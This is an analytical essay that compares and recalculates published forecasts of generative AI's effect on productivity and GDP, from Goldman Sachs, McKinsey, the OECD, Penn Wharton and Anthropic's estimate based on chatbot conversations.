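Hatzius and colleagues first estimated how much US work is exposed to automation by AI. O\*NET, the US database of occupations, sorts work into 39 general activities and rates the difficulty of each on a seven-point scale. Based on earlier research, they judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39, such as processing information and scheduling, up to difficulty 4. Reviewing a budget is rated 4, and studying international tax law is rated 6. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, with shares of 46 percent in office support, 44 percent in law and 6 percent in construction.

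The quarter does not enter the growth figure directly. The economists used it to sort workers into three groups:

| Exposed share of the job | Assumed effect | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | AI replaces the worker | 7% |
| 10–49% | AI helps the worker | 63% |
| Under 10% | None | 30% |

Goldman Sachs chose these cut-offs "for illustration", but it used the 7 percent in its main estimate and was still using 6 to 7 percent in 2026.

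Three effects make up the 1.5 points. Firms save the labour of displaced workers, AI makes other workers more productive, and most of the displaced find new jobs that are slightly less productive than their old ones. For the second effect, Hatzius and colleagues used five studies, published between 2019 and 2022, of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Output per worker grew 1.7 to 6.8 points a year faster after adoption, with a median of 2.6. (Acemoglu co-wrote one of the five, which found 1.9.) These studies predate chatbots, and the economists conceded that this made the results "hard to extrapolate". Firms that adopt a new technology early may also have been about to grow anyway.

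The inputs imply more than the published total of 1.5 points a year. If 63 percent of workers gain 2.6 points a year, the whole economy gains 1.6 points. If another 7 percent were replaced over ten years and all found equally productive work, that would add another 0.7 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues drew the three effects as stacked bars but put numbers only on the totals, so the exact calculation is unclear.

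In their scenario without displacement, the 70 percent of workers who are exposed to AI all keep their jobs, and the economy gains 1.2 points a year (1.3 in the chart). This implies that each exposed worker gains 1.7 to 1.9 points a year, close to the lowest of the five studies. Over ten years, output per exposed worker would rise about 20 percent, the same as if each handed a sixth of their work to AI. That is fairly modest, since the economists thought AI could take over 25 to 50 percent of the workload in most exposed occupations. Assuming that nearly every exposed worker gets this gain is bolder.

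### The range and the starting date

Hatzius and colleagues called the estimate "highly uncertain" and gave a range of 0.3 to 3.0 points. They got it by changing one assumption at a time:

| Scenario | Added labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI (difficulty 2) | 0.3 |
| Gains spread over 30 years | 0.5 |
| Gains spread over 20 years | 0.7 |
| Slightly less powerful AI | 0.8 |
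| No displacement | 1.2–1.3 |
| Main estimate (difficulty 4) | 1.5 |
| Slightly more powerful AI | 2.4 |
| More displacement | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful AI (difficulty 6) | 2.9 |

Combining two pessimistic assumptions, much less powerful AI and a thirty-year adoption, gives 0.1 points a year, which is below the bank's range and equal to Acemoglu's figure for labour productivity. But models in 2026 can do much of what the bank rated as difficulty 6, so its own scale would now give a figure nearer to 2.9 points, provided firms use the models.

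The ten years start when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in 2023. With the electric motor and the personal computer, productivity began to grow faster at that level of adoption, about twenty years after each invention. In early 2026, fewer than a fifth of US establishments used AI for any business function, according to Census Bureau data cited in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so by the bank's definition the decade of faster growth had not yet begun.

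Hatzius and colleagues also left the estimate out of the bank's baseline forecasts because they were too unsure what AI would be able to do and how quickly firms would adopt it. The 1.5 points are therefore an estimate of what would happen if AI "delivers on its promise", not Goldman's forecast for this decade.

### Does 1.4 points a year make 7 percent?

Goldman Sachs estimated the worldwide gain at 1.4 points a year over ten years. That compounds to 14.9 percent, about twice the 7 percent rise in world GDP that Hatzius and colleagues derived from it. A 7 percent rise over ten years requires only 0.68 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues do not explain the difference in the March 2023 report.

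That July, Kamel (2023) explained in *Generative AI set to boost global labour productivity in next decade* that the 7 percent is the direct effect. Kamel added that the gain would be closer to 13 percent if very few workers lost their jobs permanently and firms invested enough to match the rise in labour productivity.

The investment condition alone can account for most of the gap. Suppose AI lets the same workforce do 14.9 percent more, but firms buy no additional equipment. Output then rises by roughly 14.9 percent times labour's share of income. The gain is 7.2 percent if that share is 50 percent, and 8.2 percent if it is 57 percent. On this reading, the 7 percent and the 15 percent are the same forecast before and after firms invest. The 1.4 points would then already include the investment, so they are not comparable with the 7 percent.

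In October 2023, Goldman Sachs raised its long-run estimate from a range of 7 to 13 percent to a range of 10 to 15 percent (Cabral, 2023, *Generative AI's economic contribution likely to rise, Goldman Sachs says*). People still quote the 7 percent figure.

It is a level gain, although readers could take the original summary's phrase, "annual global GDP by 7%", for a yearly one.

### 300 million jobs

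The claim that AI threatens 300 million jobs comes from the same report. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 18 percent of work worldwide, which they expressed as "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs". The figure is a sum of parts of jobs, so if AI could do a quarter of the work in each of 1.2 billion jobs, that would count as 300 million full-time jobs, even if nobody were dismissed.

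It also measures exposure, with no allowance for cost, adoption or the new work that people might take up. Which workers it covers is unclear too. Eighteen percent of the world's roughly 3.4 billion workers would be about 600 million, so the bank presumably counted only some countries or some kinds of employment.

The bank's own estimate of job losses is much smaller. In 2026 it forecast that AI will eventually displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or about 11 million, Lichtenberg reports. The 1.5-point estimate assumes that most displaced workers find other jobs. Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, expects that US unemployment in ten years is "not going to be that different" from the present 4.1 percent, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026).

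### What the bank put in its forecasts

When Goldman added AI to its forecasts in October 2023, the effect was far smaller than 1.5 points. It expected nothing measurable in the United States until 2027, when AI would add 0.1 points to growth, rising to 0.4 points by 2034. In that year, AI would add an average of 0.3 points in other rich countries and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging economies. In China, it would add 0.2 points, bringing growth to 3.2 percent, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

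If AI's boost to annual US growth rises steadily from 0.1 percentage points in 2027 to 0.4 in 2034, US output ends up about 2 percent higher. That is about a seventh of 15 percent, the bank's maximum estimate of what AI could add to world GDP in the long run.

Slow adoption explains much of the difference. Goldman's economists gave two more reasons. Their forecasts already included the normal contribution of new technology, and computers and communications have supplied much of productivity growth for decades, so adding all of AI's effect would count some of it twice. They also thought underlying productivity growth was slowing, in which case AI would partly make up for a decline. The double-counting problem applies to every forecast that adds AI's gain to an unchanged trend, including Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's, although neither paper deducts anything for it.

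By October 2025 Goldman Sachs expected US productivity to grow by 1.7 percent a year through 2029 and 1.9 percent in the early 2030s, and potential GDP to grow by 2.1 and then 2.3 percent (*What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?*, 2025). AI therefore adds a few tenths of a point to the forecast, about as much as the bank's changes to its immigration assumptions.

### The exchange with Acemoglu

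In June 2024 the bank put the two views side by side. Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, an issue of a Goldman newsletter for investors, interviewed Acemoglu and set his numbers against those of Joseph Briggs, one of the two economists who had written the 2023 report:

| | Acemoglu | Briggs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks affected | 4.6% | 25% |
| Productivity gain | 0.5% | 9% |
| GDP gain over ten years | 0.9% | 6.1% |

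The two figures in the first row measure different things. Briggs's 25 percent is the share of tasks that AI will "ultimately" automate, while Acemoglu's 4.6 percent is the share that firms will find worth automating within ten years. Before excluding tasks not worth automating, Acemoglu had 20 percent exposed, close to Briggs's 25, so most of their disagreement over tasks is about cost and timing. Briggs accepted that automating many exposed tasks does not pay today, but he expected costs to fall as they usually do with new technologies.

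Briggs's other two numbers show TFP rising by 9 percent and GDP by only 6.1 percent, although GDP should rise by more than TFP once firms invest, as it does in Acemoglu's column. The 9 percent is most likely the long-run gain of 15 percent multiplied by a labour share of 0.6, which would make it a TFP figure comparable with Acemoglu's. The 6.1 percent is then probably the part of the GDP gain that arrives within ten years. Nathan and Grimberg, however, describe both as gains over the next decade. The 6.1 percent is also about three times the 2 percent that the bank's own growth forecast implied for 2034, and the deduction for double counting can explain only part of the difference.

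The other difference is what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Briggs counted the output they produce in other jobs and the new kinds of work that AI makes possible. Acemoglu left new tasks out and told Nathan that such benefits are "not a law of nature". The bank's economists attributed over 80 percent of the gap between the forecasts to the share of tasks automated and the reallocation of labour. They attributed the rest to smaller differences over cost savings and how much more the remaining workers can produce. Better experiments would do little to settle this disagreement or the one Acemoglu has with Aghion and Bunel.

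Acemoglu said the two sides differed more over timing than over what AI might eventually do. He also doubted that more data and computing power would improve models quickly, because nobody can say what it would mean for a customer service tool to be twice as good. AI agents have since arrived sooner than he expected.

Goldman's staff also disagreed with one another. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, was more pessimistic than Acemoglu. He argued that the technology was so expensive that it would have to solve complex problems to justify roughly $1 trillion of planned spending, and he said it was not designed to do that.

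### What the bank has found since

Briggs said in 2024 that AI had not yet had much effect on productivity growth. In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, he cited studies of individual uses that averaged a gain of about 25 percent. By then, the experiments were being used to support the forecast, which had been made without them.

In March 2026 another of the bank's economists, Ronnie Walker, still found no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption at the economy-wide level". Companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks reported a median gain of around 30 percent, mainly in customer support and software development. But only 10 percent of S&P 500 companies had measured the effect on any task, and 1 percent had measured it on earnings. Managers with disappointing results have little reason to announce them to investors, so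 the 30 percent is probably too high as an average. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues similarly found small effects across the economy so far, and thought the recent pickup in US productivity probably came from causes older than generative AI.

The bank's research on computers suggests that such a delay is normal. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Elsie Peng compared industries that invested in computers at different rates. The investment slightly reduced productivity growth in the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 points in year twelve. If AI followed the same timing from ChatGPT's launch in 2022, its gains would arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034, close to the dates in the bank's forecast. For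 every dollar of computer hardware, firms had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and reorganisation, and most of the reorganising did not begin until the mid-1990s. So far, spending on AI hardware has risen faster than spending on computers did at the same stage, but spending on reorganisation has risen more slowly.

Peng's result also weakens the 2023 estimate. Hatzius and colleagues were reassured that their 1.5 points a year roughly matched the gains that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. But they measured those gains by how much productivity growth sped up across the whole economy, and some of that speedup had other causes. Peng isolated the part associated with investment in computers, which even at its peak was less than half as large. Peng's estimate of 0.6 points may be too low, because comparing industries misses any gain that reached all of them at once.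 Goldman's official view remains that AI will "meaningfully boost" productivity growth over the next decade.

### McKinsey: 63 uses and a larger total

In *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, McKinsey estimated the dollar value of 63 uses of the technology, such as answering customers or drafting code, across 16 business functions. For each use, it estimated how much AI could save as a share of what companies worldwide spend on that function. Where AI would increase sales instead, McKinsey converted the extra revenue into an equivalent saving. The estimates totaled $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year, about three quarters of it in customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

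The larger figure, $6.1 to $7.9 trillion, includes the first, so adding the two would count the 63 uses twice. It also includes the time that people would save by using generative AI throughout their ordinary work, beyond the 63 uses. To estimate that time, the consultants judged how far AI could take over each of about 2,100 work activities.

Goldman's 7 percent, or "almost $7tn", implies a world economy of about $100 trillion. On that base, McKinsey's first figure is 2.6 to 4.4 percent of world GDP and its second is 6 to 8 percent. The second range includes Goldman's 7 percent, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates rest largely on their publishers' judgement of which activities AI can do. Neither used economy-wide data on what generative AI had achieved, because none existed in early 2023.

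McKinsey's trillions also describe what AI could save if companies everywhere used it fully in an economy like that of 2022, with no date for when that would happen. McKinsey's growth estimate, which allows for adoption, is an extra 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year until 2040. Over 17 years, that adds up to 1.7 to 10.7 percent. Reaching $6.1 to $7.9 trillion by 2040 would take an extra 0.35 to 0.45 points a year, in the upper half of that range. The growth estimate also assumes that people whose work AI takes over move to other work at which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022.

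Two misreadings of these figures are common. Cabral describes the $2.6 to $4.4 trillion as corporate profits, but competing companies would pass much of the saving on to customers. Bontadini and colleagues give McKinsey's growth forecast as 3.5 points a year, which seems to come from its range of 0.5 to 3.4 points for all automation technologies, including robots and older software. Generative AI accounts for 0.1 to 0.6 points of that range. Setting Acemoglu's 0.12 against 3.5 therefore compares generative AI doing existing tasks with the fastest case for all automation.

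### Measured gains beside estimated ones

McKinsey cites the customer support and coding studies close to its own estimates for the same functions, and a reader could easily assume that the estimates came from the studies:

| Function | What the study measured | McKinsey's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 14% more issues resolved per hour (12% less time per issue) | 30–45% of the function's costs |
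| Software engineering | 56% less time on one task | 20–45% of yearly spending on the function |

McKinsey's range for software, 20 to 45 percent, is rightly below the 56 percent time saving measured on the toy web server, because engineers do much besides writing new code. If AI saved 56 percent of the time on tasks like that one and nothing elsewhere, such tasks would have to make up between 36 and 81 percent of the work to give McKinsey's range. The low end is plausible, but no study of finished software has found anything near 45 percent. The trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company imply 21 percent less time per pull request. The developers with all three kinds of AI tool issued 30 percent more releases, equivalent to 23 percent less time for each. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain they attribute to developers' own use of AI is equivalent to about 32 percent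 less time per pull request.

McKinsey's estimate for customer support, a saving of 30 to 45 percent, is two and a half to nearly four times what the study measured. McKinsey also expected generative AI to answer some customers without a human agent, which the study did not test. It thought this could cut the number of contacts that people handle by up to half, depending on how much a company had already automated. If the remaining agents spend 12 percent less time on each contact, as in the study, and wages are the only cost, AI must handle 20 percent of contacts by itself to save 30 percent, and 37 percent to save 45 percent. Companies also pay for software and offices, so the real shares would have to be higher.

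Chatbots may well reach those shares, and by 2026 some companies have handed a good deal of routine support to them. But the study of 5,172 agents provides no evidence of this, because every customer in it dealt with a person. The rest of the estimate comes from McKinsey's own databases of company spending and its experts' judgement, and the firm sells advice on adopting AI. Outsiders cannot inspect the databases or rerun the calculation with other assumptions, as they can with Acemoglu's. A reader who trusts only the measured gain can replace the 30 to 45 percent with 12 percent, which cuts McKinsey's estimate for customer service by 60 to 73 percent.

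## The OECD and Penn Wharton: adding industries and adoption over time

Outsiders can check more of the next two forecasts than of McKinsey's, because both start from Acemoglu's published formula and their economists disclose the inputs. At the OECD, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal, Matthias Schief and co-authors calculate the gain separately for each industry and base adoption speeds on those of earlier technologies. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects the gain year by year. The OECD estimates that AI will add between 0.25 and 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth, while Penn Wharton projects an average of about 0.15 points a year over the first ten years.

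### One calculation for each industry

The OECD team uses three factors:

TFP gain in an industry over ten years = task-level gain × exposed share of its tasks × share of firms that adopt AI

The exposed shares come in two versions, both based on the human ratings collected by Eloundou and colleagues. The baseline gives half weight to tasks that need added software, and the "expanded capabilities" version counts them in full. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) puts average baseline exposure in rich and large economies at 52 percent for IT services, 48 percent for finance, and 10 to 20 percent for construction. With a task-level gain of 30 percent and adoption by 40 percent of firms, finance gains 5.8 percent over the decade, while construction, at 15 percent exposure, gains 1.8 percent.

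To add the industries up, the team uses a model of an economy in which industries buy from one another. If AI makes IT services cheaper, a bank that buys them has lower costs even if it uses no AI itself. Prices also respond, so customers may change what they buy, and workers may change industry. Without these effects, the three factors give a gain of 2.5 percent over ten years with 36 percent exposure and 23 percent adoption, and 6 percent with 50 percent exposure and 40 percent adoption. These gains match the team's two main results for the United States in 2024, and both exposure figures are within the range it reports for rich countries. The model therefore probably changes the US total little in the main scenarios. It matters more when gains are concentrated in a few industries.

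### Where the 30 percent comes from

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues have used a task-level gain of 30 percent since 2024. In a brief on the 2025 paper, they explain that they averaged the three most precisely estimated effects in the literature to avoid relying on experiments in which AI happened to do especially well. But a precise estimate can still come from an unusual task.

For the 2026 paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, reviewed seven studies and converted them to one unit:

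| Task | Gain as reported | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 15% | 15% |
| Coding, freelancers | 56% | 126% |
| Professional writing | 40% | 67% |
| Consulting | 39% | 39% |
| Everyday writing and reading, UK | 29% | 41% |
| Coding, three companies | 26% | 26% |
| Coding, Ant Group (China) | 53% | 70% |
| Average | 37% | 55% |
| Average without coding | 31% | 41% |

The appendix gives 57 percent as the average of the last column, but its seven rows average 55. The 30 percent is close to the average of the reported gains without coding, which mixes time savings with output gains. Filippucci and colleagues call 30 percent conservative because the converted average is 41 percent. Under the strict form of Hulten's theorem, the input should be the average of the logarithms, 0.33, so on the team's own evidence 30 percent is only about a tenth too low. The consulting result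 measures graders' scores instead of speed, but the converted average is still 41 percent without it.

The OECD team applies a 30 percent gain to every exposed task in every industry and, unlike Penn Wharton, does not let it grow as AI improves. Bottlenecks are a reason to think 30 percent is too high. Programming is the work where AI has helped most, yet even developers who used every kind of AI tool issued only 30 percent more software releases.

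### Adoption curves from older technologies

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last users join. The OECD team assumes that AI will follow one of three such curves:

| Scenario | Earlier technology | Adoption after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23% |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40% |
| Fast | Mobile phones | 60% |

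The team counts the ten years from the first easy-to-use version of each technology, which it takes to be the electric motor for electricity, the IBM PC for computers and ChatGPT for AI. The slow figure of 23 percent is a share of firms. Acemoglu used the same number, taken from a study of image recognition, as the share of tasks worth automating.

The 60 percent figure is the least secure of the three because it is the share of people who had a mobile phone, as Filippucci and colleagues had no data for firms. Buying a phone is also much easier than rebuilding a company's main work around a new tool. However, they report that business use of AI rose by about 50 percent between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, and adoption would reach around 60 percent if that growth continued along an S-curve. The quality-adjusted cost of AI models also fell by about 80 percent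 in two years. They still treat the medium path as the central one, because firms need to invest in data, skills and new ways of working before AI can do much in their core business.

A country's current use of AI determines where it starts on the adoption curve, but that use is hard to measure. The team estimates that only about 4 percent of firms in OECD countries used AI in their core business in 2024. Many countries have no comparable survey, so the team predicts their adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation, which gives 0.04 percent for India. Other surveys put Indian adoption about 50 percent above the American level, or 9.3 percent, more than 200 times the first estimate. The team calculates results with both figures and mostly discusses those based on the higher one.

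The formula also treats a firm that adopts AI as using it in all its exposed tasks. Filippucci and colleagues would prefer to measure how intensively firms use AI across tasks, but statistical agencies do not collect that data.

### Why the OECD estimates rose

The team has published three main ranges, in two different units. The figures in brackets are conversions with the usual multiplier of 1.5:

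| Paper | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, United States | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| 2025, US and other highly exposed G7 countries | (0.27–0.87) | 0.4–1.3 |
| 2026, 65 US industries | 0.3–0.9 | (0.45–1.35) |

The 0.9 in the 2024 paper is for labour productivity and the 0.9 in the 2026 paper is for TFP, so the later estimate is 50% larger when both are expressed in the same measure.

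The bottom of the range has barely changed, and the top rose because the team added the mobile-phone scenario in 2025. Increasing adoption from 40 to 60 percent multiplies every industry's gain by 1.5, which raises the TFP gain from 0.6 points to 0.9. The summary of *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) omits the adoption rate, but its "up to 0.9" matches this calculation. The task-level gain stayed at 30 percent, so new experiments did not cause the increase. The lower figure of 0.3 comes from the conference version, in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026).

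The range also depends on the country. The 2025 estimate for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points of labour productivity. The five most exposed industries make up about 15 percent of those economies, compared with a quarter in the United States, and firms there are adopting AI more slowly. In a separate exercise, Filippucci and colleagues found that differences in adoption matter more than differences in industry mix.

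*AI Meets Trade* adds purchases across borders. In its medium scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Countries that lag in adoption still benefit from cheaper imports, which account for up to half the gain in some Latin American and central and eastern European countries. But a country that does not adopt AI at all may gain little, because its exports also face cheaper competitors. These estimates count only future gains, subtracting the AI use that firms had already reached, whereas the team's earlier papers counted all gains.

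How large these gains look depends on the baseline. The 2024 paper compared them with OECD productivity growth of 1 to 1.5 percent a year in past decades. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the OECD's 2026 report on growth uses a G7 average of 0.6 percent for 2014 to 2023 and calls the gain from AI close to double that. The medium scenario's 0.5 to 1 point is 0.8 to 1.7 times that average. The blogger uses the top US figure, 1.3 points, to calculate that GDP would be about 13 percent, or $4 trillion, larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. Filippucci and colleagues warn against simply adding their estimates to existing growth projections, which would cause the double counting that Goldman's economists tried to avoid.

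### The Baumol effect

In the simple formula, an industry keeps its share of spending however cheap its product becomes. In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how spending can instead shift towards industries that improve slowly, making the economy's growth depend more on them.

An invented economy has 50 accountants and 50 carers, with equal spending on accounting and care. AI doubles what an accountant can do and does nothing for care. With fixed weights, as in Hulten's theorem, total output rises by 41 percent. But if customers insist on the two services in the same proportion as before, the economy needs only 33 accountants, and the other 17 become carers. Output of both services then rises by 33 percent, and care takes two thirds of spending instead of half. If the 17 accountants cannot change jobs, the amount of care cannot grow, so customers want no extra accounting and the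 gain is zero.

Real customers are less rigid. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily they buy more of whatever has become cheaper. At 1 they keep the shares of spending constant, and at 0 they never change the mix. The formulas in the OECD team's appendix give these results for the same economy, with a second case whose gains are closer to the team's industry estimates:

| Elasticity | Can workers change industry? | Gain if accounting improves 100%, care 0% | Gain if accounting improves 20%, care 2% |
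|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no difference | 41% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 37% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | No | 33% | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 34% | 10.3% |
| 0.1 | No | 8% | 7.6% |

With gains of 20 and 2 percent, the Baumol effect barely reduces the overall gain unless demand hardly responds to price and workers can't change industries. Moving workers into the slower industry helps because, when they can't move, the price of accounting has to fall much further before customers buy the extra output.

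The OECD results follow the same pattern. *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) includes a more extreme scenario in which task-level gains reach 100 percent in the few most exposed industries, demand responds little, and neither workers nor capital can move. In that scenario, the Baumol effect removes a third of the total gain. The effect disappears in a scenario where AI combined with robots also speeds up physical work, because the gains are spread more evenly. The 2026 paper concludes that the effect is small if customers switch readily enough or if workers and capital can move freely.

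According to Filippucci and colleagues, productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, yet the industry's share of the economy's value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

The model places these limits only between industries. AI-written code waiting for review is a bottleneck inside one company, but the OECD team's formula still counts the full 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort at 0.25, so the losses inside firms could be larger than those between industries.

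### Penn Wharton: 1.5 percent by 2035

The Penn Wharton Budget Model published its estimate in September 2025. The estimate uses Acemoglu's formula, including the step that scales savings down by labour's share, and adds an adoption rate that changes each year.

Penn Wharton estimates that AI could do 40 percent of work, measured by pay. That is twice Acemoglu's share, although both start from the same ratings. The difference comes mainly from the middle category of the five-step index that Acemoglu used. AI could do 50 to 90 percent of each task in this category, but the category's score is 0.5. Penn Wharton says Acemoglu read that score as a percentage and left these tasks out. Penn Wharton counts them at 70 percent, the midpoint of the range. Using the original scores as weights gives an overall estimate of 38 percent, so the choice of midpoints makes little difference. Exposure rises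 with pay up to about the 80th percentile of earnings, where AI could do around half the work, and then falls.

Penn Wharton assumes that firms will automate 23 percent of exposed work. Like Acemoglu, it takes this figure from image recognition, so the assumption has the same weaknesses. That puts the affected share of GDP at just under 10 percent. The group expects this share to reach about 15 percent over two decades, as more tasks become worth automating and the exposed industries grow faster than the rest.

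Where firms use AI, the group assumes it cuts labour costs by 25 percent at first, rising to 40 percent over the coming decades. The starting figure is a rough average of seven studies, two of which measured hiring outcomes instead of costs. One found that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were 17 percent more likely to start the job, and the other that help with writing a CV raised the chance of being hired by 8 percent. The remaining five average about 32 percent, so including the two hiring studies lowered the estimate. The rise to 40 percent is a projection, but some increase is more plausible than the OECD team's fixed 30 percent, given how much AI agents have added since 2023.

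With a labour share of 0.57, the starting inputs give 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.57, or 1.3 percent. The later inputs give 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 3.4 percent. The adoption curve determines how fast the economy moves from the first figure towards the second. Penn Wharton based the curve on the PC, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone, each of which reached roughly 40 to 50 percent of workers by the end of its first decade and spread slowly after that. Generative AI started slightly ahead. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 26 percent of US workers used generative AI at work, while 25 percent used computers three years after the IBM PC's release.

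| Year | AI's contribution to TFP growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 | 0.20 (peak) |
| 2035 | 0.17 |
| 2040 | 0.09 |
| 2045 | 0.05 |
| 2055 | 0.04 |

These yearly contributions add up to about 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Penn Wharton gives the same percentages for GDP, but these estimates leave out firms' matching investment. Including that investment raises the 2035 figure to about 2.6 percent. In a "very preliminary" calculation, the group expects AI to reduce US federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

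The boost never quite reaches zero because Penn Wharton expects the industries most exposed to AI, whose productivity already grows faster than average, to take up a growing share of the economy. The OECD team expects fast-improving industries to shrink as a share of spending whenever demand responds weakly to lower prices. There are precedents for both, since software and professional services have been growing, as Penn Wharton says, while computer manufacturing shrank. The disagreement hardly affects a ten-year forecast, but almost all of the roughly 0.8 percent gain that Penn Wharton adds between 2055 and 2075 depends on it.

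The group says that its estimate does not cover changes in product quality, new products or AI's effect on innovation, and that new data could change it significantly.

### What faster adoption would change

The OECD team publishes one average rate for the whole decade, but the yearly boost would change over that time. If AI use in core business rises from 4 percent of firms to 40 percent in ten years, along an S-curve that eventually reaches every firm, it would rise by about 1 percentage point in the first year and 6 in the tenth. An average boost of 0.6 points of TFP a year would then be about 0.2 points at the start and 1.1 at the end, and still growing. In Penn Wharton's forecast, the boost is fading by then, so the two forecasts differ even more over the late 2030s than over the next ten years.

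The speed of adoption also affects them differently. In the OECD formula, the gain is proportional to the share of firms that adopt. *AI Meets Trade* estimates gains about 50 percent larger on the mobile-phone path and about 40 percent smaller on the electricity path. Faster adoption brings gains forward, so growth also slows sooner.

In Penn Wharton's calculation, the speed of adoption matters much less, because adoption only covers the tasks already judged worth automating. Even if the whole gain it expects by 2055 arrived by 2035, that would be 0.29 points a year, barely above the OECD's lowest estimate from 2024. Dropping the 23 percent limit would do far more, raising the 2035 gain from 1.5 to around 6 percent, about the same as the OECD's higher estimate from 2024. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much exposed work they assume is ever worth handing to AI, which can't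 be worked out from an adoption curve.

Both teams assume that a firm gains as soon as it adopts AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues studied industrial AI in American factories between 2017 and 2021 and found that productivity and profits fell at first after adoption, mostly at older businesses. The firms that had adopted earliest and survived grew faster later. If generative AI works the same way, quick adoption would lower measured productivity in the first few years, before any projected gains appeared.

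## Anthropic: growth estimated from chatbot conversations

The OECD and Penn Wharton teams, like Acemoglu, took their time savings from a few published experiments. In November 2025 Anthropic instead used people's conversations with its own chatbot, Claude. Its researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, about 15 times Acemoglu's figure in the same unit. They did not offer this as a prediction, because they assumed that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that AI gets no better during that time.

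### From a conversation to a growth rate

Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations from the free and paid versions of Claude's website. They gave Claude each transcript and asked it to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. On average, Claude estimated that the work would take about 90 minutes without AI and that using AI saved about 80 percent of the time. The savings varied a lot between tasks. Claude estimated that some curriculum planning would take a teacher 4.5 hours and had taken users 11 minutes, but that AI saved only 20 percent of the time on checking diagnostic images.

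The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O\*NET and to the wages of the occupations that do them, which valued the average piece of work at $55. They also needed to know how much of the economy's work each task represents, and Claude supplied that too. It estimated, for instance, that programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code. Multiplying that fraction by the occupation's share of all US wages gives the task's weight, and Hulten's theorem adds the tasks up:

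Gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of US pay × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

Tasks that did not appear in the sample count as zero. The sum is about 0.18, or 1.8 percentage points a year over ten years. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 gives 1.1 points of annual TFP growth. Software developers account for 19 percent of the gain, while restaurants, construction and shops contribute very little. The study's summary gives the rise in productivity growth as "1.8%", meaning 1.8 percentage points.

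The logarithm for an 80 percent saving is 1.61, so a total of 0.18 implies that the affected tasks make up about 11 percent of US pay. Acemoglu's figure is 4.6 percent. The gap between the two estimates is the product of three differences. Anthropic counts 2.4 times as much work, assumes a time saving three times as large (80 percent against 27), and roughly doubles the result by using logarithms.

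Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, attributes the whole difference between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's estimates to time savings, because both cover 18 to 20 percent of pay. But Acemoglu then drops three quarters of that work as not worth automating, and Anthropic does not. Adhikari's explanations for Anthropic's larger time savings are more convincing. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, the estimates of Claude's contribution come from Claude itself, and the models have improved since the experiments.

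### Checking Claude's time estimates

In the first of two tests of the estimates, Tamkin and McCrory reworded the question and ran both versions on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so Claude is consistent, though its answers to both versions could be wrong in the same way.

The second test used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had recorded both a forecast and the time actually spent. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its ranking of the tasks by length had a correlation of 0.44 with the true ranking, compared with 0.50 for the developers' forecasts. The researchers call Claude's result only slightly worse. The gap was wider on the logarithms of the times, which the growth formula uses, with correlations of 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Claude overestimated the time for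 short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, and its estimates were too high overall.

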